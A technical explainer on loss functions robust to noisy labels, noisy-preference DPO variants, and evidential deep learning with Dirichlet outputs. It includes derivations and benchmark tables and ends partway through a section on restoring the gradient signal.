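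The same factor slows learning. An untrained network gives each of 100 classes a probability of about 0.01, so its first gradients are about 1% of those under cross-entropy. A correctly labelled but difficult image also has a low p_c, so it contributes little to training under absolute error. Ghosh and colleagues noted that the gradient saturates and left finding better ways to minimise the loss as an open problem. The slowdown is severe with many classes, which helps to explain why absolute error reached only 9.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in Mao, Mohri and Zhong's comparison.

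### Compromises between cross-entropy and absolute error

Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018, interpolates between the two losses:

L = (1 − p_c^q) / q

Generalized cross-entropy is defined as (1 − p_c^q)/q, where p_c is the predicted probability of the recorded class. It equals absolute error at q = 1 and approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_c^q. With the common setting q = 0.7, this weight is 0.93 when p_c is 0.9 but only 0.04 when p_c is 0.01, so labels that the model rates as unlikely have little influence. The weight of 0.04 is still four times the weight under absolute error, which lets training get started. The loss on one example can't exceed 1/q, which is 1.43 at this setting.

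Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second term to cross-entropy, in which the prediction and the label change places:

L = −α Σ y_k log p_k − β Σ p_k log y_k

The label vector contains zeros, so an implementation replaces log 0 with a negative constant such as −6. With −6, the second term equals 6β(1 − p_c), a multiple of absolute error. Despite its name, the full loss isn't symmetric in Ghosh and colleagues' sense, because it still contains cross-entropy. With both weights at 1, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by 1 + 6p_c. A label to which the model assigns high probability therefore gets up to seven times the weight of a label with low probability, which keeps about the same influence as under cross-entropy alone.

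Normalisation can make any positive loss symmetric. Ma and colleagues (2020) divide the loss for the recorded label by the sum of the losses for all K labels, so that the normalised losses add up to 1. For the prediction (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), normalised cross-entropy is 0.10, 0.33 or 0.57, depending on the label. Normalised cross-entropy often trains poorly, as absolute error does. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) measured 29.5% accuracy with it on clean CIFAR-100, compared with 71.4% for cross-entropy.

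Active–passive losses try to repair this by adding two robust losses. The active one raises the probability of the recorded class, and the passive one also lowers the probability of other classes. A common pair is normalised cross-entropy plus reverse cross-entropy, the second term of symmetric cross-entropy. Each part is symmetric, so the sum is too. In Hu and Ma's test, this pair reached 68.0% on clean CIFAR-100. However, it needs two weights. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues, 2025) found that badly chosen settings greatly reduced the accuracy of this and other robust losses.

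*Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) relaxes the symmetry condition. Suppose the labels for one input have weights w_1 to w_K, and one weight w_t is the largest. A loss is asymmetric if the prediction that minimises the weighted sum w_1 L(p, 1) + … + w_K L(p, K) puts all its probability on class t. This family includes symmetric losses as a special case, along with many convex losses, which are easier to minimise. The guarantee holds for any noise that leaves the true class as the most common recorded label, and it doesn't require knowing the noise rate.

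### Newer losses and their results

Fractional classification loss adjusts its own robustness during training. Kurucu and colleagues add absolute error to a modified cross-entropy:

(−log p_c)^(1−μ) / Γ(2 − μ)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers, and μ lies between 0 and 1. At μ = 0 the term is ordinary cross-entropy, and at μ = 1 it is a constant, which leaves only absolute error. Gradient descent sets μ along with the network's parameters. A larger μ lowers the loss on implausible labels but raises it on plausible ones, so gradient descent can't simply push μ to an extreme. On CIFAR-10, μ rose close to 1 under 60% and 80% noise and fell towards 0 with clean labels. Training took about 37% longer than with cross-entropy.

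Lemire Paquin and colleagues build symmetric losses by subtraction instead of division. They take the loss for the recorded label and subtract the average loss over all K labels, so the results always sum to zero. For cross-entropy, the logarithm in the softmax formula cancels and leaves a function of the logits:

L = −z_c + (z_1 + … + z_K)/K

This is the multi-class unhinged loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues proved that, apart from scaling and an added constant, it is the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and doesn't increase as the recorded class's logit rises. Label smoothing, after rescaling, also approaches this loss as the smoothing rate goes to minus infinity, which is consistent with the good results that Wei and colleagues got with very negative rates.

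Unlike absolute error, the unhinged loss has a gradient of the same size for every example, so correctly labelled examples keep their full influence after the network has learned them. But the loss has no lower bound, so the network's scores would grow without limit. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prevent this by rescaling each score vector to length 1 or by adding batch normalisation. Their α-MAE loss combines the unhinged loss with absolute error, and the parameter α sets the mixture.

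Hu and Ma combine two other constructions. Target separation takes the loss for the recorded label and subtracts a multiple of the losses for the other labels. Binary reduction compares the recorded class with each other class i through the ratio p_c / (p_c + p_i). When p_c is small, this ratio is very sensitive to p_i, so the network can't easily raise the probabilities of a wrong label and unrelated classes together. Hu and Ma believe networks do this when they overfit to noisy labels. In their tests on human labels, the two constructions worked better together than separately. They call the combined losses BEF and BQF, after the exponential and quadratic functions used to build them.

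All three studies tested the new losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with similar networks. The table gives test accuracy with 40% noise, and "active–passive" means normalised plus reverse cross-entropy:

| Study | Loss | CIFAR-10, symmetric | CIFAR-10, class-dependent | CIFAR-100, symmetric | CIFAR-100, class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurucu and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 58.0% | 75.0% | 40.7% | 41.4% |
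| | Generalised cross-entropy | 83.0% | 74.8% | 59.0% | 42.6% |
| | Active–passive | 85.2% | 76.8% | 36.5% | 39.9% |
| | Fractional | 86.1% | 75.9% | 59.2% | 43.1% |
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 69.7% | 75.4% | 47.8% | 45.5% |
| | Generalised cross-entropy | 74.3% | 75.3% | 56.4% | 40.2% |
| | Active–passive | 86.0% | 77.8% | 58.0% | 42.5% |
| | α-MAE | 88.2% | 77.0% | 65.9% | 42.0% |
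| Hu and Ma | Cross-entropy | 58.1% | 73.6% | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| | Generalised cross-entropy | 82.3% | 72.8% | 57.5% | 41.9% |
| | Active–passive | 85.9% | 78.0% | 58.1% | 42.1% |
| | BQF | 87.6% | 81.1% | 64.6% | 60.3% |

Under symmetric noise, every new loss beat cross-entropy by a wide margin, but on CIFAR-10 their gain over the older active–passive loss was only about 1 to 2 points. Under class-dependent noise, only BQF did much better than cross-entropy. Most of the other robust losses did little better, and some did worse.

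The same loss can score very differently across studies. Generalised cross-entropy ranges from 74.3% to 83.0% on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, and the active–passive loss from 36.5% to 58.1% on CIFAR-100, so comparisons are only reliable within a study. The learning-rate schedule can matter more than the loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues also trained with a constant rate that dropped to a tenth of its value for the last 5% of training. On CIFAR-100 with class-dependent noise, this raised α-MAE from 42.0% to 65.0%, above BQF's score in the table. Cross-entropy rose only from 45.5% to 49.1%.

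The gains are smaller on Clothing1M, where the label errors are real. Hu and Ma measured 68.0% accuracy with cross-entropy, 69.6% with the active–passive loss and 69.9% with BQF. DivideMix, a much more elaborate procedure, reached 74.8% in its own study. Robust losses helped more on human labels for CIFAR-10. On the noisiest set, CIFAR-10N Worst, BQF raised accuracy from 61.8% to 81.8%, and α-MAE reached 81.3% in the other study.

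### Robust losses can overfit late in training

A guarantee about the lowest expected loss doesn't stop a network from memorising a finite training set. Hu and Ma tracked test accuracy on CIFAR-100 under five kinds of noise for generalised cross-entropy and for an active–passive combination with an asymmetric loss. Accuracy rose quickly at first with both losses, but under several kinds of noise it later levelled off or fell as the networks fitted wrong labels.

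The gradient of generalised cross-entropy may explain this. A wrong label to which the model assigns probability 0.01 still has a weight of 0.04. If shared features or many epochs of small steps raise that probability to 0.5, the weight rises to 0.62, so memorisation speeds up once it has started.

Toner and Storkey trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. Generalised cross-entropy reached 60.0% accuracy, no better than cross-entropy, but it reached 79.0% when they added their bound on the training loss. The bound raised symmetric cross-entropy from 59.0% to 84.7%. A robust loss may therefore still need early stopping or some other limit on how closely the network fits its labels.

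### The cost in calibration

Most robust losses are not proper, so their population optimum is not the label distribution. Absolute error, the improper penalty 1 − p_c from earlier, is minimized by putting all the probability on the most likely class. Asymmetric losses have the same optimum by definition. This optimum is correct when the true class is certain and only the labels are noisy, but it is overconfident when the input itself is ambiguous.

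Generalised cross-entropy pushes predictions part of the way towards certainty. Minimising its expected value, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives p_k proportional to η_k^(1/(1−q)), where the exponent is 3.33 at q = 0.7. Toner and Storkey derived this optimum and that of symmetric cross-entropy, and interpret both losses as forward corrections with a hidden, non-linear noise model.

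The table gives the optimal probability of the most likely class in two cases. In the first, the true class is certain but the labels have 40% symmetric noise, as in the ten-class example. In the second, the labels are clean but the label distribution is (0.7, 0.3):

| Loss | Certain class, noisy labels | Ambiguous input, clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 1 | 0.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.60 | 0.70 |
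| Forward or backward correction, true T | 1 | 0.70 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.998 | 0.94 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy, both weights 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 |

Only the corrections that use T are right in both cases, because a recorded label alone doesn't show whether labels vary because of errors or because the example is ambiguous. They lose this advantage if T is wrong. For example, if T assumes that 20% of the labels in each class are flipped when none are, forward correction turns the (0.7, 0.3) in the second case into (0.83, 0.17).

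Temperature scaling can partly correct the predicted probabilities. Dividing the logits by 1/(1 − q), or 3.33 at q = 0.7, turns the optimum of generalised cross-entropy back into the distribution of the recorded labels. This correction is impossible for absolute error, since label distributions of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1) both lead to the same optimum, (1, 0).

The rescaling that Lemire Paquin and colleagues use has a different side effect, which is to limit the predicted probabilities. If ten scores form a vector of length 1, their softmax can't give any class more than 0.24 for any image. The scores need a new scale before they can be used as probabilities. The accuracies in the benchmark table don't reflect any of these differences because they depend only on which class ranks first.

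### Noisy preferences in language-model training

Developers often train language models on human choices between two answers to the same prompt. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score and computes the probability that a person prefers answer a over answer b as the sigmoid of a's score minus b's. Developers fit the model by minimising binary cross-entropy, with the human choice as the label.

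Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on these choices without a separate scoring model. To score an answer, DPO takes its log-probability under the model being trained, subtracts its log-probability under a fixed reference model, and multiplies the difference by a constant. If h is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, the loss is −log sigmoid(h).

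People sometimes choose the worse answer by mistake. The standard noise model, which *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) also uses, flips each preference with a fixed probability ε below one half. This is symmetric noise with two classes. An early response, conservative DPO, is label smoothing under another name. It gives the recorded choice a weight of 1 − ε and the opposite choice a weight of ε. In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan showed that both this loss and plain DPO are biased when preferences are flipped. Their robust version is

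[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

which is exactly the backward correction for two classes. With ε = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the choices carry no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real noise rates between 0.05 and 0.2.

With ε = 0.2, conservative DPO stops widening the gap h for a single comparison when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.8. The robust version keeps increasing h even at a probability of 1. It is unbiased on average, but it trains the model to fit every recorded choice, including the mistakes.

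More recent methods do not assume a single flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a flip depend on the comparison. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give full weight to choices that match the model's ranking and less weight to the others, much as low-loss selection does for images. They fine-tuned a language model on data with 10% to 30% of the preferences flipped. The share of comparisons its answers won did not fall as the flip rate rose, and was higher than with plain DPO on the unflipped data. The original choices may therefore have contained mistakes too, although reducing some weights could also help by limiting overfitting.

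The assumed rate of wrong labels, ε, is hard to set when people really disagree. If 80% of annotators prefer one of two answers, the other 20% may have made a mistake or may have different tastes. The corrected loss is lowest when the model gives the majority's answer a probability of 1 if ε = 0.2, or 0.8 if ε = 0. The annotators' choices on this pair fit both explanations equally well, so setting ε requires other evidence, such as an expert check of a sample.

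## How an evidential loss trains a network to predict a Dirichlet distribution

The losses discussed so far train a network to output a single set of class probabilities, which can't distinguish the fair coin from the unknown Swahili word. An evidential loss instead trains the network to output a distribution over class probabilities, which should be narrow when the network has a lot of evidence and wide when it has little. The best-known version is from *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018).

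### A distribution over class probabilities

With two classes, the unknown is one number p, the probability of the first class. The Beta distribution gives each value of p between 0 and 1 a density proportional to

p^(α_1 − 1) × (1 − p)^(α_2 − 1)

where α_1 and α_2 are positive parameters. If both are 1, the density is flat, so all values of p are equally plausible. A label of the first class has probability p, so by Bayes' rule each such label multiplies the density by p, which adds 1 to α_1. Each label of the second class adds 1 to α_2.

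The parameters therefore work like counts. Adding 7 labels of the first class and 3 of the second to a flat Beta(1, 1) gives Beta(8, 4), which has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13. With 700 and 300 labels, the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.014. Someone who has seen a coin land on heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses has a Beta(501, 501), which has a narrow peak at its mean of 0.5. Someone guessing the meaning of the Swahili word has a Beta(1, 1), which has the same mean but is flat.

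The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to K classes. Its density is

Γ(S) / (Γ(α_1) × … × Γ(α_K)) × p_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

where Γ is the gamma function and S = α_1 + … + α_K is the total concentration. The mean probability of class k is m_k = α_k/S, and its variance is m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1). For a given mean, a larger S makes the distribution narrower.

Three classes are easy to picture. Every set of class probabilities is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one class, and the centre stands for equal probabilities:

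- With parameters (1, 1, 1), the density is flat over the whole triangle.
- With (100, 100, 100), it is a small spot at the centre. The three classes are equally likely, and there is little doubt about that.
- With (50, 50, 1), it lies near the middle of one edge. The evidence is split between two classes and nearly rules out the third.

Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, trained an evidential network to classify three species of iris by petal length and width. For a flower in the region where two species overlap, the predicted Dirichlet density lay between the corners for those species. For a flower far from the training examples, the density was almost flat, whereas an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks still favoured two of the species. These are hand-picked points from a very small dataset, and Ulmer and colleagues warn that the usual way of training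 does not reward this behaviour.

In Sensoy and colleagues' method, the Dirichlet parameters are all at least 1, so the distribution can't have two separate peaks. It can represent an even chance of cat or dog, but not the opinion that the image clearly shows one of the two, with uncertainty only about which one.

### Evidence, belief and vacuity

Sensoy and colleagues take their interpretation of the Dirichlet from subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning about uncertain probabilities. It builds on Dempster–Shafer theory, which divides a total belief of 1 among sets of possible answers. Belief in the set of all answers means "I don't know". The evidential method uses a simplified version, with a belief b_k for each single class and an uncertainty u for the set of all classes:

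b_1 + … + b_K + u = 1

The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each class, and the other quantities follow from it:

α_k = e_k + 1
S = e_1 + … + e_K + K
b_k = e_k / S
u = K / S

The uncertainty u is called the vacuity. With no evidence, every α_k is 1, so the Dirichlet is flat and the vacuity is 1. The mean probability of class k, α_k/S, equals b_k + u/K, which is b_k plus an equal share of the vacuity.

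Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes and evidence of 40 for one of them. That class has α = 41 and the other nine have α = 1, so S = 50. The belief in the class is 0.8, the vacuity is 0.2, and the mean probability is 0.82. The table compares this case with others. Its last column gives the entropy of the mean probabilities as a share of the maximum, log 10:

| Evidence | S | Vacuity | Highest mean probability | Entropy |
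|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 40 for one class | 50 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 20 for each of two classes | 50 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 4 for each of ten classes | 50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 400 for one class | 410 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Vacuity depends only on the total evidence, so it is 0.20 whether the 40 units support one class or all ten. Entropy depends only on the mean, so it is the same when there is no evidence as when the evidence is spread evenly over the classes.

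The method adds 1 to the evidence for every class, which affects the predicted probabilities more when there are many classes. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, point out that with 100 classes, evidence of 100 for one class and none for the others gives that class a mean probability of only about 0.5. Subjective logic doesn't require adding 1, so they replace it with an adjustable constant λ. With λ = 0.1, the same evidence gives 0.91. The network could also reach 0.91 with λ = 1 by outputting evidence of 1,000, because evidence is learned and has no fixed unit. Changing λ therefore changes how much evidence the network needs for a confident prediction, which also changes the vacuity.

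### Replacing softmax

An evidential network can have the same layers as an ordinary classifier, except that a function with non-negative outputs replaces softmax. Sensoy and colleagues suggest ReLU. Grefsrud and colleagues used softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), a smooth function that is always positive. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses the exponential. The choice affects both the prediction and the vacuity. The table shows the results for two sets of logits with the same differences:

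| Output function | Class 1 mean, logits 2, 1, 0 | Vacuity | Class 1 mean, logits −3, −4, −5 | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.67 | – | 0.67 | – |
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Softplus | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Exponential | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

Softmax gives the same probabilities for both sets, but the evidential outputs depend on the overall level of the logits. When all the logits are low, the evidential outputs give almost equal probabilities and a vacuity close to 1. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the vacuity ranges from 0.21 to 0.50 depending on the output function, so a vacuity value can only be interpreted together with the output function and the training that produced it. ReLU also blocks the gradient where it outputs zero, as the next section explains.

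Chen and colleagues consider this change to the output the essential part of the method. When they replaced softmax with softplus plus a constant and kept an ordinary cross-entropy or squared-error loss, their score for detecting unfamiliar inputs rose by more than 4 points.

### Three ways to compare a Dirichlet with a label

Each training example comes with a single recorded class c rather than a target Dirichlet distribution, so the loss has to compare the predicted distribution with that class. Sensoy and colleagues considered three such losses.

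One is to average the probability of the label over the Dirichlet and take the negative logarithm. Multiplying the Dirichlet density by p_c only raises one exponent by 1, so the average is a ratio of the constants in front of two Dirichlet densities. Since Γ(x + 1) = xΓ(x), this ratio simplifies to α_c/S, the mean. The loss is

−log(α_c/S) = log S − log α_c

The average is the marginal likelihood of the label, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy applied to the mean probabilities.

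Another option reverses the order, taking the logarithm before averaging. This gives the expected cross-entropy, the average of −log p_c over the Dirichlet. To calculate it, let B be the integral of p_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1) over all sets of class probabilities. Differentiating log B with respect to α_c brings down a factor of log p_c inside the integral, so the derivative is the average of log p_c. But log B also equals log Γ(α_1) + … + log Γ(α_K) − log Γ(S). If ψ denotes the digamma function, which is the derivative of log Γ, then differentiating this expression gives ψ(α_c) − ψ(S). The loss is therefore

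ψ(S) − ψ(α_c)

When α_c and S are whole numbers, this is the sum 1/α_c + 1/(α_c + 1) + … + 1/(S − 1). In the example with evidence of 40 for the recorded class, the sum runs from 1/41 to 1/49 and comes to 0.201, compared with 0.198 for the marginal likelihood.

The expected cross-entropy is always larger than the cross-entropy of the mean prediction, because it also penalises the spread of the Dirichlet. The gap is roughly (1/α_c − 1/S)/2. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) proved in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/S, as long as the mean probability of the label stays above some fixed level.

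The remaining option is the expected squared error, the average of (y_1 − p_1)² + … + (y_K − p_K)² over the Dirichlet. The average squared distance from a fixed number is the squared distance of the mean plus the variance, so the loss is

Σ (y_k − m_k)² + Σ m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1)

The first sum is the Brier score of the mean probabilities, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet. In the example, they are 0.036 and 0.006, which add up to 0.042.

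The table shows how the three losses fall as evidence for the recorded class grows, with no evidence for the other nine:

| Evidence for the label | Log marginal likelihood | Expected cross-entropy | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.303 | 2.829 | 0.982 |
| 10 | 0.598 | 0.619 | 0.257 |
| 40 | 0.198 | 0.201 | 0.042 |
| 400 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.001 |

Sensoy and colleagues chose squared error because the two logarithmic losses produced "excessively high belief masses" and were less stable. They left the explanation to future work, but the table suggests a possible reason. All the losses keep falling as evidence for the label grows, but the decrease slows faster under squared error. One more unit of evidence lowers the log marginal loss 2.6 times as much as the squared error when the evidence is 40, and more than 17 times as much when it is 400. Training with a logarithmic loss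 therefore pushes a network harder to keep increasing its evidence after it already fits an example.

Sensoy and colleagues state that they chose the squared-error loss for the original 2018 method, but Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) write in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* that most of the 2018 analysis used the marginal likelihood.

Sensoy and colleagues also proved three properties of the squared-error loss. For each class, the variance part is smaller than the error part, so fitting the label takes priority over narrowing the distribution. Adding evidence for the label lowers the error part, as does removing evidence from the class with the largest parameter if that class isn't the label. These results describe how the loss behaves on one training example at a time, and they don't show that a trained network will output little evidence for an unfamiliar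 input, since no such input enters the loss.

Chen and colleagues drop the variance part and apply squared error to the mean alone, because the variance part always rewards a narrower Dirichlet. If S grew without limit, the distribution would shrink to a single point and the network would again predict one set of probabilities. However, the error part also rewards unlimited evidence for the label, and the variance accounts for only 15% of the loss in the example. In Hayta and colleagues' tests on recordings of 30 spoken words, networks had an accuracy of 96.6% whether they were trained with the full expected squared error or with squared error at the mean.

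### The penalty on evidence for other classes

A network trained with the data term alone can output evidence for the wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a large circle in a handwritten digit, which is good evidence for a zero but also appears in some sixes. If the training set has few such sixes, reducing the evidence the circle provides for zero would raise the loss on the zeros by more than it lowers the loss on the sixes. The network therefore keeps outputting evidence for zero on those sixes.

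They wanted the total evidence to fall to zero on examples that the network can't classify correctly, and so added a penalty. It is calculated in two steps:

1. Set the parameter of the recorded class to 1 and leave the others unchanged. This gives modified parameters α̃_k, with sum S̃, from which the evidence for the label has gone.
2. Compute the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet to the modified one. This is the average, over the modified Dirichlet, of the logarithm of its density divided by the flat density.

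The flat density is the constant Γ(K), and the average of log p_k is ψ(α̃_k) − ψ(S̃), so the penalty is

log[Γ(S̃) / (Γ(K) × Γ(α̃_1) × … × Γ(α̃_K))] + Σ (α̃_k − 1)(ψ(α̃_k) − ψ(S̃))

It is zero only if there is no evidence for any class other than the label. The next table keeps the evidence for the label at 40 and adds some for one other class:

| Evidence for the other class | Expected squared error | Penalty at full weight |
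|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.087 | 2.76 |

Five units of misleading evidence add 0.045 to the data term and 2.76 to the penalty. At full weight, the penalty discourages such evidence much more than the data term does, even when the network classifies the example correctly.

A penalty this large could stop a network from learning, because most predictions are poor early in training and the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to output no evidence. Sensoy and colleagues therefore multiply it by min(1, t/10), where t is the epoch number. The network then has time to find useful patterns before the penalty reaches full weight in the tenth epoch.

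Later studies use different schedules. *probly* phases in the penalty over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and over 5 epochs on ImageNet, where the final weight of 0.01 would reduce the 2.76 in the table to 0.03. Hayta and colleagues phase it in over 400 or 600 epochs, depending on the data term. The weight and schedule affect how much evidence the network outputs, and therefore the vacuity that users see.

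### Does the penalty help?

Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty goes beyond its stated purpose. It was meant for examples that the network gets wrong, but it pushes down evidence for other classes on every training example. A badly written 3 really does look somewhat like an 8, and a good classifier should be able to register that. They trained evidential networks on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty. The evidence figures are averages per test image:

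| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the true class | 282.9 | 1,122.7 |
| Evidence for other classes | 1.7 | 49.1 |
| Evidence on unfamiliar inputs | 29.0 | 471.0 |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| Score for detecting unfamiliar inputs | 82.3 | 84.5 |

Without the penalty, accuracy and detection were both slightly better, but total evidence on unfamiliar inputs was much higher, at 471 instead of 29. With ten classes, those totals correspond to vacuities of 0.02 and 0.26. Detection can work well at either level because it depends only on the order of the scores, but a user who took a vacuity of 0.02 to mean strong evidence would be badly misled. Chen and colleagues also found that the penalty helped on noisy test data, and they don't rule out using it in some applications.

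Hayta and colleagues found a clearer benefit from the penalty in selective prediction. They withheld uncertain predictions, setting the threshold so that 99.9% of the remaining ones were correct, and measured the share of all test recordings that received a correct prediction. With vacuity as the uncertainty measure, adding the penalty raised this share from 47.1% to 81.6% for networks trained with expected cross-entropy, and from 62.0% to 80.4% for softmax networks, with evidence computed from the exponentials of the logits. The improvement is large, although the shares varied a lot between runs, especially without the penalty.

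With entropy as the uncertainty score, the plain softmax network answered 88.4% of the recordings correctly at the same threshold without the penalty and 84.5% with it. The penalty seems to matter mostly to people who want to use vacuity itself. Davies and colleagues suspect that it also changes what vacuity measures, by lowering the total evidence wherever classes overlap. If so, vacuity partly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, a problem discussed in the section on what the total evidence measures.

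### The experiments of 2018

Sensoy and colleagues tested the method on the small LeNet network. They used MNIST and five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), and compared it with softmax and several established ways of estimating uncertainty:

| Method | MNIST accuracy | Accuracy on five CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with weight decay | 99.4% | 76% |
| Dropout, left on at test time | 99.5% | 84% |
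| Ensemble of networks | 99.3% | 79% |
| Best network with uncertain weights | 99.3% | 84% |
| Evidential | 99.3% | 83% |

The evidential network matched softmax's accuracy on MNIST and beat it by 7 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 classes, even though predictions with no evidence counted as errors. The new output therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, in these tests. Dropout did slightly better on both datasets, so the gain over softmax doesn't show that evidential training is especially accurate. Accuracy also rose towards 100% as Sensoy and colleagues withheld more of the predictions with high vacuity.

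One demonstration used an image of a handwritten 1, rotated in steps through 180 degrees. The softmax network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, both with high probability. The evidential network's class probabilities dropped sharply after about 50 degrees, and its uncertainty rose. This shows the intended behaviour, but on only one image.

In a broader test, the MNIST networks classified images of letters from the notMNIST dataset, and the CIFAR-10 networks classified images from the five classes they had not been trained on. No prediction could be right, so an ideal network's predictions would have the highest possible entropy, which is log 10 for the MNIST networks and log 5 for the CIFAR-10 networks. The evidential networks' predictions came closer to this maximum than those of any other method tested.

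Sensoy and colleagues used the entropy of the mean probabilities for these comparisons because the other methods don't produce a vacuity. The results therefore support the evidential network's predicted probabilities, but they aren't direct evidence that vacuity detects unfamiliar inputs. The graphs also show entropy only for the unfamiliar images, so a network that was uncertain about everything would do well on them too. A full test would compare familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as AUROC does.

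The last experiments used adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. Sensoy and colleagues made them with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel's value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, dropout kept the highest accuracy but was overconfident in its wrong predictions. The evidential network made more mistakes, but its wrong predictions had high entropy. On the CIFAR-10 classes, its wrong predictions again had higher entropy than those of the other methods.

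This advantage disappeared under stronger attacks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) attacked four kinds of network with Dirichlet outputs, including Sensoy and colleagues', using projected gradient descent, which improves the attack over many small steps. The networks misclassified the altered images with about the same uncertainty as they had for the originals, so none of the four could reliably detect the attacks. In one example, small changes to a picture of a frog led to predictions of "deer" and "bird", with a total concentration at least as high as for the original.

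## Where evidential training stalls and when it reduces to cross-entropy

An evidential network should output little evidence for an input unlike anything it has learned. Early in training, this includes many of the training examples. The functions that keep evidence non-negative flatten out near zero, so an example with no evidence has almost no influence on the network, even though its label is available. When the evidence is large, evidential losses become almost the same as ordinary ones.

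### How the learning signal disappears

The marginal-likelihood loss, log S − log α_c, has the simplest gradient of the three data terms. Each unit of evidence for any class raises S by 1, and each unit for the recorded class c also raises α_c by 1. The derivative with respect to the evidence is therefore 1/S − 1/α_c for the recorded class and 1/S for every other class.

With ten classes and no evidence, S is 10 and every parameter is 1, so the derivative is −0.9 for the recorded class and 0.1 for the others. Softmax's p − y has the same values when the prediction is uniform, so up to this point the signal is as strong as in ordinary training.

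But the network produces logits, and the chain rule multiplies each derivative by the slope of the function that turns a logit into evidence. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative logits. The slope of softplus is sigmoid(z), and that of the exponential is exp(z), which equals the evidence itself. The table gives the gradient on the recorded class's logit when all ten logits are equal:

| Value of all ten logits | Softmax | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential |
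|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.90 | −0.45 | −0.28 | −0.66 |
| −2 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| −5 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

Softmax doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, so its gradient stays at −0.9. At a level of −5, the softplus and exponential gradients are 150 times smaller than softmax's. With ReLU, the example's gradient is zero, so only updates from other examples can bring its logits back above zero.

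Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, proved that the gradient vanishes at zero evidence for all three data terms and all three output functions. They recommend the exponential because it has the largest slope for negative logits. But its slope at a logit z is 1 + exp(z) times that of softplus, so for negative logits the advantage is at most a factor of two, and it disappears as the logits fall.

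The exponential helps more when a network has a lot of evidence for a wrong class. If that evidence is 100 and the other nine classes have none, S is 110 and the derivative for the wrong class is only 0.009. ReLU and softplus leave this almost unchanged, while the exponential multiplies it by 100 to give 0.91, about the same as softmax.

The penalty on evidence for other classes does not solve the problem, because it reduces the evidence for the wrong class without raising the evidence for the recorded class. In the same example, at full weight and with ReLU, the penalty adds 0.08 to the gradient on the wrong class's logit, nine times as much as the data term. The example may end up with no evidence for any class, in which case the network stops learning from it.

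The initial gradient also depends on the data term. At zero evidence, the derivative of the expected squared error with respect to the label's evidence is −0.19 with ten classes and −0.02 with 100. For the marginal likelihood, it is −0.9 with ten classes and −0.99 with 100. With 100 classes, the squared error, which Sensoy and colleagues chose for its stability, therefore starts with about a fiftieth of the marginal likelihood's gradient.

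### Restoring the signal

Pandey and Yu demonstrated the stall on four MNIST images. They trained LeNet without dropout, using ReLU and the expected squared error. The network learned two of the images but produced no evidence for the other two, so its training accuracy stayed at 50%. A softmax network quickly fitted all four.

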